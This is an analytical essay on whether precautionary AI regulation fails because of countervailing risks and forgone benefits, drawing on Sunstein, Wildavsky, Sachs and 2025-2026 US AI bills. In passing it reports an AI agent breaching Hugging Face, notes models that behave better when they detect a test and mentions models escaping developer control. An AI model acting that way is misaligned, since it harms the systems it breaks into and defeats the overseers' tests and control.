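# Risk-Risk Tradeoffs and Forgone Benefits as Objections to Precautionary AI Regulation

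## Precaution, its hidden costs, and how to test the objection

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of proof of harm is no reason to leave a possible danger unregulated. West Germany founded its environmental policy on an early form of the principle in the 1970s, and treaties adopted it in the following decades. Lawmakers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, proposing to act before anyone knows how likely the most capable systems are to cause a catastrophe, or when. Critics reply that a rule against one danger may create or increase another (a countervailing risk), and may prevent or delay something good, such as a medicine or a safer machine (a forgone benefit). Lawyers and economists developed both objections in disputes over chemicals, nuclear power and drugs, long before anyone raised them against AI rules. Whether they defeat a particular rule depends on what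 the rule does and how strict a version of the precautionary principle it is based on.

### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle has no single text. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states facing serious or irreversible damage may not treat scientific doubt as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This demand is modest, because it covers only grave threats and measures worth their cost, and each state applies the approach only as far as its means allow. A government can follow this wording and still reject a rule because it is too expensive.

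Six years later, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped bring 32 people, among them treaty negotiators, activists and scientists, to the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), went further. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even where some causal links remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". It is not limited to grave threats and does not mention cost. A less famous sentence requires whoever applies the principle to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action", but the statement does not explain how to weigh them.

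In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) places versions of the principle on a continuum from weak to strong. Under the weak version, uncertainty about a serious harm does not by itself rule out cost-effective protection. Sunstein regards this as a truism, but a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty first. In a poll he cites, nearly one American in five wanted no costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure of the problem. Under the strong version, a possible harm creates a presumption of strict regulation, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to proceed. In his account, the presumption requires only minimal scientific plausibility and holds even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Some wordings are stricter still. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that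 risky activities should not go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur", a standard that no new technology could meet if officials took it literally.

In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, the law professor Richard Stewart (2002) draws a finer division, which Sunstein reproduces, between four types of precaution. Under the nonpreclusion type, uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm does not bar regulation. The margin-of-safety type keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects. The best-available-technology type requires people whose activity might do substantial harm to use the best protective technology unless they can show that the activity presents no appreciable risk. The prohibitory type bans such activities unless the people responsible can show the same.

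Nonpreclusion is another name for the weak version. Technology requirements and bans that uncertainty alone can trigger are strong versions, and Stewart rejected them as conceptually unsound and bad for social welfare. He still thought regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information before a risky activity proceeds. A defender of AI rules can use both points to make a substantial case without relying on the strong versions.

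### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who decides before the evidence is complete may allow something harmful or block something safe or useful. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, have long argued that the agency fears the first error far more than the second.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, explains the incentive with an imagined boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug kills him, reporters interview his parents, and people blame the company and the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured, his parents and his doctor probably never find out. Nobody complains, so nobody corrects the mistake, whereas a bad drug on the market brings complaints, legal penalties and medical review. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015),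 the economist Alex Tabarrok says the unseen victims are in an "invisible graveyard".

Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA team that reviewed recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, telling him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is one critic's anecdote, but the incentive to delay is plausible.

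The asymmetry is less certain outside medicine. The Wingspread participants made nearly the opposite complaint about pollution and toxic substances, that victims have difficulty proving a particular product harmed them. A cancer caused by a solvent looks much like any other cancer, so the people harmed when a regulator wrongly allows the solvent may be as anonymous as Tommy. AI could produce either pattern. An AI agent's break-in to a company's servers has a date, a victim and a developer to blame, while a gradual loss of trust in what people read has none of these.

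Researchers also disagree about how often regulators wrongly block things. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked 88 cases that critics had cited as needless regulation against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with "high confidence" or better, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern leaf corn blight. In about a third the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of needless precaution is misplaced.

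The result is a fair reason to be wary of the critics' lists of horror stories, but it is weaker evidence that wrongful blocking is rare. Hansen and Tickner excluded cases in which a rule traded one risk for another, which critics also complain about. Their method also starts from alarms that somebody noticed and wrote about, so the 88 would not include a product that companies never developed because a rule made it unprofitable.

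The swine flu case also makes the two errors look less distinct than they first seem. Hansen and Tickner count the 1976 programme as needless precaution, which led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. Miller counts the FDA's approval of the vaccine that year as a classic case of wrongly allowing, because it caused temporary paralysis in a small number of patients. Both descriptions are accurate. The epidemic was the target risk, the danger that the measure was meant to reduce, and the paralysis was a countervailing risk that came with the measure. (The technical labels only add to the muddle. Miller calls wrongly blocking a type 2 error, while Hansen and Tickner call needless regulation a false positive, which in statistics is a type 1 error.)

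### Five objections and a ladder of measures

Critics of precaution press five main objections:

- Precaution contradicts itself: as Sunstein argues, every course, including inaction, carries some risk, so the strong version forbids them all.
- Prevention stops learning. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that societies become safer largely by trial and error, and a rule that forbids unproven trials cuts off the lessons.
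- Rules create new risks, as when a ban on nuclear power leads a country to burn more coal.
- Delay costs lives, because people die while they wait for a treatment or a safer machine.
- Restraint helps rivals: a country that holds back its own developers may hand the lead to a less careful one.

The charge of contradiction is a point of logic, and it concerns the strong version only. The others are mostly claims about what will happen if a government adopts a given measure, so nobody can assess them against "AI regulation" in general. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, who complain that the media describe them all as "AI legislation". Their own framework sorts the measures by the harm, the design of the intervention, and the actor it targets. For the present purpose it helps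 to sort them by how much they stop. From light to heavy, with American examples as of early December 2026:

1. Disclosure and incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general models of the day) to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States* (2026), explains.
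2. Independent audit. Illinois has introduced annual outside audits of compliance, beginning in 2028.
3. Testing before release. The revised FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe, would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system of evaluations for advanced models.
4. Licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would forbid the release of an advanced model without prior approval.
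5. Slowdown, which lowers the pace of frontier development. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It works system by system, so it is only a partial example.
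6. Pause or ban. There is no law here, but the law firm's briefing Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bipartisan support for bans on superintelligence, and a newly elected congressman from Michigan who called for a pause on AI development.

In these examples, only the two lightest rungs have become law; the rest are bills or demands. That may change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress.

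How strict a regulation should be and which version of the precautionary principle to hold are separate questions. Sunstein suggests that under the weak version, weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. So someone can support licensing without holding the strong version, if the evidence is good enough. Who bears the burden of proof also matters. All three of the serious federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would let the government block dangerous models, as would a Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, which is close to the Wingspread burden of proof.

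A rival draft from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reverses the default. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic would be subject to such a law, so it has an interest in a high bar. But anyone who objects to "government power to block AI models" has to specify which of these two powers they mean.

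The objection that regulation delays benefits gets stronger as the rules get stricter. A company that must publish a safety framework can still release its model on the day it planned, so almost nobody waits longer. A licence delays release for as long as the review takes, so the objection is stronger when reviews are longer, and it is strongest against an open-ended pause. The objection about learning reverses as rules get stricter, because incident reports give everyone more to learn from and a ban on development gives them less. A standing power to order a shutdown is harder to assess. It delays nothing until an official uses it, though the prospect might put off investors, so the harm it does depends on how often, and how wisely, officials would use it.

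Light measures can still do harm if they are badly designed. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that excessive content restrictions could make language models refuse legitimate questions from students and researchers, and that limits on automated decisions may return those decisions to people, who have biases of their own.

A burdensome rule can fail to reduce the risk it targets. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. When a rule removes little of the target risk, even a modest forgone benefit can outweigh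 the reduction.

Someone who has to judge one of these objections against an actual rule can put the following questions to it:

1. Which rung does the rule stand on, and does its defence need the strong version of the principle or only the weak one?
2. If the rule wrongly allows or wrongly blocks something, can anyone notice the mistake and undo it?
3. How much of the target risk would the rule remove, and what other risks would it add or reduce, compared with what would happen without it?
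4. If the critic converts the rule's cost into deaths, what evidence supports the conversion?
5. Which benefits would the rule delay, for how long, and could people get them another way?
6. Is the expected loss from delay larger than the reduction in the risk of catastrophe?
7. Would a less careful rival really gain, given the size of the lead and how that rival is likely to respond?
8. Would a lighter or narrower rule give most of the protection at a lower cost?

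## Does the demand for precaution contradict itself?

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle cannot guide any decision, because anyone who applied it consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing. If he is right, nobody can use the strong version to defend an AI rule, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

### How the strong version forbids everything

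The argument has four steps:

1. The strong version forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and avoiding the harm is expensive.
2. Leaving an activity unregulated might cause serious harm.
3. Regulating the activity might also cause serious harm.
4. So the strong version forbids both, along with every half-measure between them.

Advocates of precaution already accept the second step, so the argument depends on the third. A rule can do harm by depriving people of something good. In the familiar case of drug review, the strong version gives a regulator no way to tell whether long trials or quick approval is the cautious choice. (How many people die because of the delay, or "drug lag", is a separate and disputed question.) Genetically modified food raises the same problem. Some people fear that the crops will damage ecosystems or human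 health, while others think that banning them could cause many deaths, because they may be cheaper and more nutritious than ordinary crops. Sunstein does not take a side, and his argument requires only that both fears be reasonable.

A rule can also lead people to use something worse, such as coal in place of nuclear power. Sunstein grants that a country could choose solar power instead, but replies that solar has problems with cost and feasibility. That reply was stronger in 2003 than it is now. Asbestos complicates the argument for both sides. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, the court that reviewed the ban pointed out that many likely substitutes also cause cancer. Yet defenders of precaution cite asbestos too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses it to show the danger of governments waiting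 for proof, because by the time researchers had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Finally, an expensive rule might cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein considers this reasonable to believe but not conclusively proved, and the strong version of the precautionary principle doesn't require conclusive proof. Defenders of precaution who accept weaker evidence that a technology is harmful must also accept weaker evidence that the rule is harmful.

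Whether the principle leads to paralysis therefore depends partly on the facts. Suppose it forbids any option for which the evidence of a harm at least as bad as *H* reaches some threshold *t*. It then forbids everything only if every option, including doing nothing, reaches *t*. If *H* is a few deaths and *t* is bare scientific plausibility, nearly every option will. If *H* is human extinction, or *t* is strong evidence, some options may be allowed, and the principle then does recommend something. Most defences of precaution work by raising *H* or *t*.

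### Why people still find the principle useful

Governments and campaigners have invoked the precautionary principle for decades without feeling paralysed. Sunstein thinks this is because they look at only some of the risks. Sometimes they do so deliberately, as when European farmers cite precaution to keep out American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. But he mainly blames five habits of mind.

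Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. In experiments, people who already owned a coffee mug valued it far more than people who did not. The harm from a new technology feels like a loss, while a benefit that a rule prevents feels like a missed gain, so the benefit counts for less. People have a related tendency to tolerate familiar dangers, such as driving, and worry about new ones that are no more likely to kill them.

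Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human interference. But Sunstein cites an estimate that human sources account for only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths that ionizing radiation causes in England each year. The belief that nature is benign explains fear of pesticides better than fear of AI, which has no natural counterpart.

The availability heuristic leads people to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made Americans much more worried about nuclear power. France has relied heavily on nuclear power without serious health problems, and has never developed a strong movement to ban it.

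Probability neglect is a different mistake, in which people picture a bad outcome so vividly that they stop asking how likely it is. In one experiment, researchers asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock that was painful but not dangerous. The median answer for the penalty was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so making the shock almost a hundred times likelier raised the median by less than half.

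The broadest habit is system neglect, changing one part of a system without thinking about the rest. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to help the inhabitants of a simulated region, and many of them, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. For example, they added cattle, which overgrazed the land. The volunteers who did well tended either to take small, reversible steps or to consider all the effects at once. Similarly, parents in New York demanded that schools remove their asbestos, but stopped when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks.

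These findings explain how sensible people could sincerely believe in an unworkable principle. They are weaker evidence that any particular precaution is a mistake, because the same habits can make people too careless. Sunstein accepts that people and societies tend to neglect the future. An AI catastrophe would have no precedent to remember, so the availability heuristic is likely to make people underrate it. For the same reason, they are likely to underrate a medicine that AI might have discovered. A legislator can't learn from psychology which of these possibilities people neglect more.

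### An exception for catastrophe

Sunstein's argument is less convincing when one possible harm is far worse than the others and nobody can say how likely it is. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. A common rule for uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. So perhaps the precautionary principle is the same rule as maximin.

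In 2003 Sunstein, who then called the rule minimax, found this plausible but raised three objections. First, people who mean maximin should say so and defend it against the alternatives. Second, the rule directs regulators' limited resources to the dangers they understand least, because assuming the worst makes those dangers look larger. Third, uncertainty often turns into measurable risk as people learn more, so gathering information may be better than acting on the worst case, especially if the precaution has dangers of its own.

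He later conceded more. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle", which lets regulators follow maximin when they face a potential catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability, as long as they consider the costs of the precautions and the dangers they would create. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule a bad general guide to regulation but found it attractive in some circumstances, for example when the worst outcomes are extremely bad and regulators cannot estimate their probability. He returned to the subject in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). The 2020 article mentions new and emerging technologies as an area in which regulators may be drawn to maximin, but it also warns that a technology may offer a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit. Advanced AI seems to carry both a risk of catastrophe and a chance of such a benefit.

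The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed the same idea more carefully in 2006. His "core" precautionary principle uses maximin only under three conditions taken from John Rawls: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count, which stops someone from rejecting a policy because of a far-fetched disaster.

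This avoids the paradox, because the principle applies only when one option has a tolerable worst case and the others do not. But few decisions are like that, and decisions about AI may not be among them. Experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the condition about probabilities is plausibly met. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about what advanced AI could add to their life compared with the risk of losing everything, but someone with an incurable disease would care a great deal. The realism condition is also disputed. If the worst realistic result of halting AI is roughly the world as it is, maximin favours a halt however unlikely an AI catastrophe may be. If it is that a reckless state builds the technology alone, the two worst cases may be equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

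Other philosophers doubt that precaution has a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. It also rejects ranking precautionary principles by strength. If that is right, "weak" and "strong" precaution are different demands rather than points on a single scale. Sunstein's argument would be unaffected, since he attacks the specific demand that ignores cost and accepts speculative evidence.

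Rules that apply only under scientific uncertainty, the kind that *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* examines, can also stop applying abruptly. If maximin applies only when nobody can estimate a probability, a single credible estimate could rule it out, and a government might reverse its policy overnight although the danger hadn't changed. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests a way around this by distinguishing two reasons for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. People may do so because they don't know the odds, or because they think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. The article argues that the second attitude is a better basis for the precautionary principle. On that view, a precise estimate of the danger from AI would not remove the reason for caution. Policymakers could also give worst cases extra weight and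 still consider other outcomes, so a large enough benefit could justify a risk.

### Attempts to repair the principle

Another group of defenders keeps precaution as a general guide and tries to state it more exactly. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, reply to charges that the principle is ill-defined, absolutist, unscientific, a mere value judgement, and likely to increase risk. They concede that it is poorly defined, more so than rival principles that courts and agencies have spent years interpreting. Their remedy is a template that fits most versions, in which some kind of action is mandatory if there is an uncertain threat. A demand to "apply the precautionary principle to AI" leaves out the details that anyone using the principle has to specify: which threats count, how much evidence is enough, what action should follow, and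 whether the action is compulsory or merely permitted.

The charge that the precautionary principle is absolutist is close to Sunstein's. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring that gives a person one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of developing cancer over a 70-year life. An absolutist would have to ban it, along with nearly everything else. Sandin and colleagues answer that the principle does not require action without any particular evidence of a hazard. They suggest that regulators can require a certain standard of evidence, such as a scientifically supported strong suspicion, and can ignore dangers whose probability is below some very low level (a "de minimis" rule). Applying the de minimis rule takes only a judgement about whether the probability is below that level, not a precise estimate.

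Both safeguards raise *t*, and they work well for food colouring. They are less helpful for AI, because people who disagree about extinction may also disagree about whether it falls above or below any reasonable threshold. Sandin and colleagues reply that precaution increases risk only when people frame a decision too narrowly, and that narrow framing would spoil any other decision rule too. In effect they accept Sunstein's remedy of looking at all the risks, but deny that it counts against precaution.

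Martin Peterson, one of the co-authors, later became a prominent critic. In a 2006 paper, he argues that the principle, stated precisely enough to choose between actions, conflicts with well-established requirements of rational choice. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, he thinks it can still guide beliefs or serve as a principle about how to make decisions. Peterson's charge differs from Sunstein's because a rule could avoid forbidding everything and still be irrational, for instance if it always rejected the option with a slightly higher chance of disaster, no matter how much good that option would do.

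The philosopher Daniel Steel offers what is probably the most practical answer to Sunstein. He requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it, and efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions. Suppose someone argues that governments should restrict frontier AI because they should restrict any activity that could, in a scientifically plausible way, cause a catastrophe. To be consistent, that person must ask whether the restriction could also cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. If it could, they cannot use this version of the principle to support the restriction.

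This turns Sunstein's objection into a test that a precaution can pass or fail. But the result depends on the choice of *H* and *t*, which an advocate could adjust until the preferred policy passes and a critic could adjust until it fails. The test is much more informative if people settle the standard of harm and evidence before they look at the policy. Defenders of precaution also have to accept that it no longer wins automatically.

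Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, makes the boldest defence. His version keeps the presumption of regulation and the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, but only for serious threats to health or the environment. His main example is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which made the EPA prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. He says this left the United States without basic toxicity data for most chemicals in cookware, toys and other everyday goods. If companies had to justify their chemicals before selling them, they would have a reason to do the research. The argument applies fairly naturally to AI developers, who also know more about their products than regulators do.

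Sachs points out that the FDA already places the burden of proof on the proponent of a new drug, as do many licensing and permit schemes. The FDA approves medicines every year, so this burden does not stop a government from acting. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Sunstein's strong version of the precautionary principle requires strict regulation even if the cost is high. Sachs would allow a law under which a company overcomes the presumption by proving that its product's benefits outweigh the costs. Sunstein's argument does not succeed against such a law, because the law takes forgone benefits into account.

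The remaining disagreement is moral. Sachs places the burden on people who sell risky products but not on the government that restricts them. He defends this partly by the incentive it creates to do research and partly by the moral obligations of people who market products that may be hazardous. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will probably agree, but someone who thinks a death from a missing drug matters as much as a death from a bad one will want to know why only the company has to prove its case. While the presumption lasts, patients wait, and a small company may abandon a product because it can't afford the studies. Sachs would not apply the principle to every risk. He thinks it is most attractive where the size or frequency of the harm is deeply uncertain, or where there are serious concerns about fairness. AI seems to meet the first description.

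### Weak precaution and the innovation principle

A defender of precaution can also fall back on the weak version, which Sunstein calls unobjectionable. He is nearly as approving of the European Commission's 2000 guidance, under which officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and keep measures proportionate. He also approves of "prudent avoidance", which means taking cheap steps against possible dangers, as long as they don't frighten people unnecessarily. But he thinks a precautionary principle with these limits is much less distinctive, because it resembles an ordinary comparison of risks.

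Industry groups have responded to the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", which the European Regulation and Innovation Forum has promoted since 2013. Under it, EU institutions should fully assess and address how a proposed rule would affect innovation. The European Commission has adopted a version of it, including for AI. On a modest reading, it requires officials to count forgone benefits, which a weak precautionary approach with a proper cost test already does. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, went further in 2019 and urged policymakers to reject the precautionary principle for AI, arguing that speculative harms should not hold back concrete benefits. But some benefits of AI, such as medicines it has not yet discovered, are also speculative. A principle that counted uncertain benefits and ignored uncertain harms would repeat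 the mistake of the strong precautionary principle in reverse.

A simple formula shows why the modest versions are compatible. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if the government allows the model and it is dangerous, and *B* the loss if the government blocks it and it is safe. If both losses are measured on the same scale, blocking the model has the lower expected loss when

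*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If the loss from a dangerous model would be 1,000 times the forgone benefit, the government should block the model once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%. If the two losses are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%. If the forgone benefit is ten times as large, the chance has to exceed about 91%. Weak precaution describes the first case and a weak innovation principle describes the last, so the same person can hold both.

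The strong versions in effect put an infinite value on one side. If *L* is infinite, any chance of danger justifies a ban, and if *B* is infinite, any chance of safety justifies a release. Someone who makes both infinite, perhaps because lives are at stake either way, cannot compare them, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

In the formula, evaluations that can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones leave *p* unchanged, and people who disagreed about the danger or the benefits beforehand will still disagree. Better tests make it easier to stop dangerous models without stopping safe ones. A regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises a limited trial of a new product, reduces *L* while everyone learns more about *p*. This is useful if the harm would stay inside the trial, but less so for a model that might escape.

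### Three AI rules

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, and on the human right to life, which they think requires states to act against threats to life. They claim only that nobody can dismiss the risk of extinction, not that extinction is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

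The legal premise is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to act does not determine which action to take, because people who might die waiting for a delayed treatment also have a right to life. So the duty would prevent a government from ignoring the danger, as the weak version already does, but the government would still need other grounds for choosing between an audit and a ban.

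An audit duty, such as the one in Illinois, is the easiest case. The weak version is enough to defend it, provided that the danger is serious and the audits are worth their cost. The Hugging Face breach is evidence of at least one serious danger. A critic can reasonably question the value for money of audits, because they are expensive or because a clean report would give false reassurance, but these objections do not show that the case for audits contradicts itself.

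A rule that requires proof of safety before release is harder to judge because much depends on what counts as proof. If a developer has to show that its model will never cause serious harm, no general-purpose model could pass, since people can use one for almost anything. The rule would then work as a ban, and Sunstein's argument would apply in full, because the rule's supporters also could not prove that withholding every model would never cause serious harm. If the developer has to show that the danger is below a stated level, or that the benefits outweigh the risks, the rule is much closer to drug approval and Sachs's defence works. Critics could still object to the delay. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act could fall into either category, depending on the standard that officials apply.

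An indefinite ban on more capable AI is the most vulnerable to this objection, especially if its supporters argue that nobody has ruled out extinction. A ban could also lead to extinction, because a less careful state might build the system in secret, or the world might face an engineered pandemic without the AI that could have helped to stop it. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to forbid a choice, the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both the ban and the failure to ban.

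To break the tie, a supporter has to argue that the evidence for one danger is much better than the evidence for the other. They might say that researchers can already study AI systems evading their controls, while the prediction that a ban would cause a disaster rests on a guess about what governments would do. A critic would reply that governments have often raced one another to build weapons. Either could be right, but both are now comparing evidence, and a supporter who shows that one danger has much better evidence no longer needs the strong version.

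The ban's indefinite length is also a problem. Supporters justify it partly by saying that people know too little about advanced AI, and that reason gets weaker as people learn more. Supporters could address this by stating in advance what evidence would end the ban. But if the ban also stopped the research that could produce this evidence, it might never end, even if the technology would have been safe.

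## When trial and error is safer than prevention, and when it is not

Wildavsky objected that most preventive rules, to some degree, stop people from making the small mistakes from which they learn how to be safe. A ban on AI development is an extreme case if it also stops the research that could justify lifting it. Unlike Sunstein's paradox, Wildavsky's argument also applies to moderate rules with a sensible cost test, so defenders of AI regulation can't answer it by adopting weak precaution.

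### "Trial without error"

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island overheated and released radioactive gases. Within days, Wildavsky's letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), defended his claim that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He thought opponents of nuclear power wanted a guarantee against error before they would allow a trial, which no new technology can offer and the steam engine could not have offered. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve later ones by finding out what went wrong with the earlier ones, which they can't do if nobody builds any.

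His second argument was about resources. Possible harms are endless, so guarding against all of them is very expensive. Small producers can't afford it, innovation slows, and a few large organisations end up managing risks for everybody. These organisations tend to respond uniformly, so they repeat any mistake everywhere. Guarding against every harm also uses up the resources society would need to deal with unexpected dangers.

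In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky added that danger and safety exist in the same objects. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview with Phillips, he gave the example of a potato, whose skin contains both vitamins and the poisons that protect the plant. Chlorine forms a weak carcinogen in drinking water, but people who drink untreated water get sick in other ways. A regulator can't ban only the harmful part of such things.

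His favourite illustration was the jogger's dilemma, which FEE's *Book Review* (1989) explains. A jogger is more likely to die during an hour of running than during an hour of rest, yet regular exercise tends to lengthen life. Someone who judged each hour separately would never run. Similarly, a government could be right about the danger of every trial it forbids and still leave people less safe. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the jogger who takes the risk also gets the benefit, whereas people injured by a new technology may never have chosen or used it.

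According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, Wildavsky generalised the idea into a "rule of sacrifice", under which a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. Competitive markets work this way, because one firm's bankruptcy need not bring down the others.

From this he drew a contrast between two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear, and learning from them. An article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky on Econlib says that resilience depends on resources people can turn to many uses, such as knowledge, wealth, energy and organisational capacity. AIDS was his example in the interview. He knew of nobody who had foreseen it, so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but a country with a strong biotechnology industry was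 in a much better position to look for one. (This is one reason why he insisted that richer societies are safer, a claim that needs evidence of its own.)

### When Wildavsky preferred anticipation

People who quote Wildavsky against regulation often leave out his exceptions. He told Phillips that his book did not reject all prevention. He said people should prevent a harm, as public-health officials do, if they know what will happen, how and when, and what to do about it without making things worse. But he thought people rarely know this much. He had asked around for any important development that somebody had predicted in his lifetime, and he said he had found none.

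Short's account of Wildavsky's book reduces the conditions to two. Anticipation is the safer strategy only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. The AI examples in the last column below are not Wildavsky's.

| Can people predict the danger? | Do they know an effective remedy? | Wildavsky's preference | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anticipation | A known security hole in a test environment |
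| Yes | No | Mostly resilience | Models that behave better when they detect a test |
| No | Yes | Mostly resilience | Cyberattacks at unknown times, whose damage backups would limit |
| No | No | Resilience | Slow changes in what people trust |

The table has no column for how bad the danger is, which matters a great deal for AI. If nobody can predict an AI catastrophe or knows how to prevent one, following the bottom row seems to mean waiting for it to happen and then recovering.

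Wildavsky did support prevention in some cases. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that a society "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover" if it had lost confidence in its institutions, or thought its surroundings so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. They then warn that a society can also ruin itself by using up its resources on evils that never arrive. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that on energy he wanted to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occur. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. His tolerance of nuclear accidents therefore depended partly on the country having other sources of electricity.

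Still, he didn't apply the exception readily. When Phillips interviewed him, he defended the release of genetically engineered organisms. He said even the critics agreed that the chance of something going wrong was remote, though they thought the result could be bad. He weighed that against the large benefits he expected within a couple of decades and called the critics' position foolish. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning for a moderately bad outcome, but it leaves out part of the harm when the outcome would end all further trials.

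### What the critics found

*The Rise of Resilience* (Boin, Comfort and Demchak, 2010) reports that *Searching for Safety* earned much praise but never inspired much empirical work. The evidence in *Searching for Safety* is a large collection of examples, which Short calls strong but "admittedly selective".

Wildavsky observed that society keeps getting safer although people keep introducing new hazards, and concluded that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short's most damaging criticism is that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through the kind of public-health monitoring that governments set up in advance. Some of the improvement that Wildavsky credited to trial and error may therefore be due to anticipation. A long record of recovery also shows only that past errors were survivable, because societies that made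 unsurvivable errors are missing from it.

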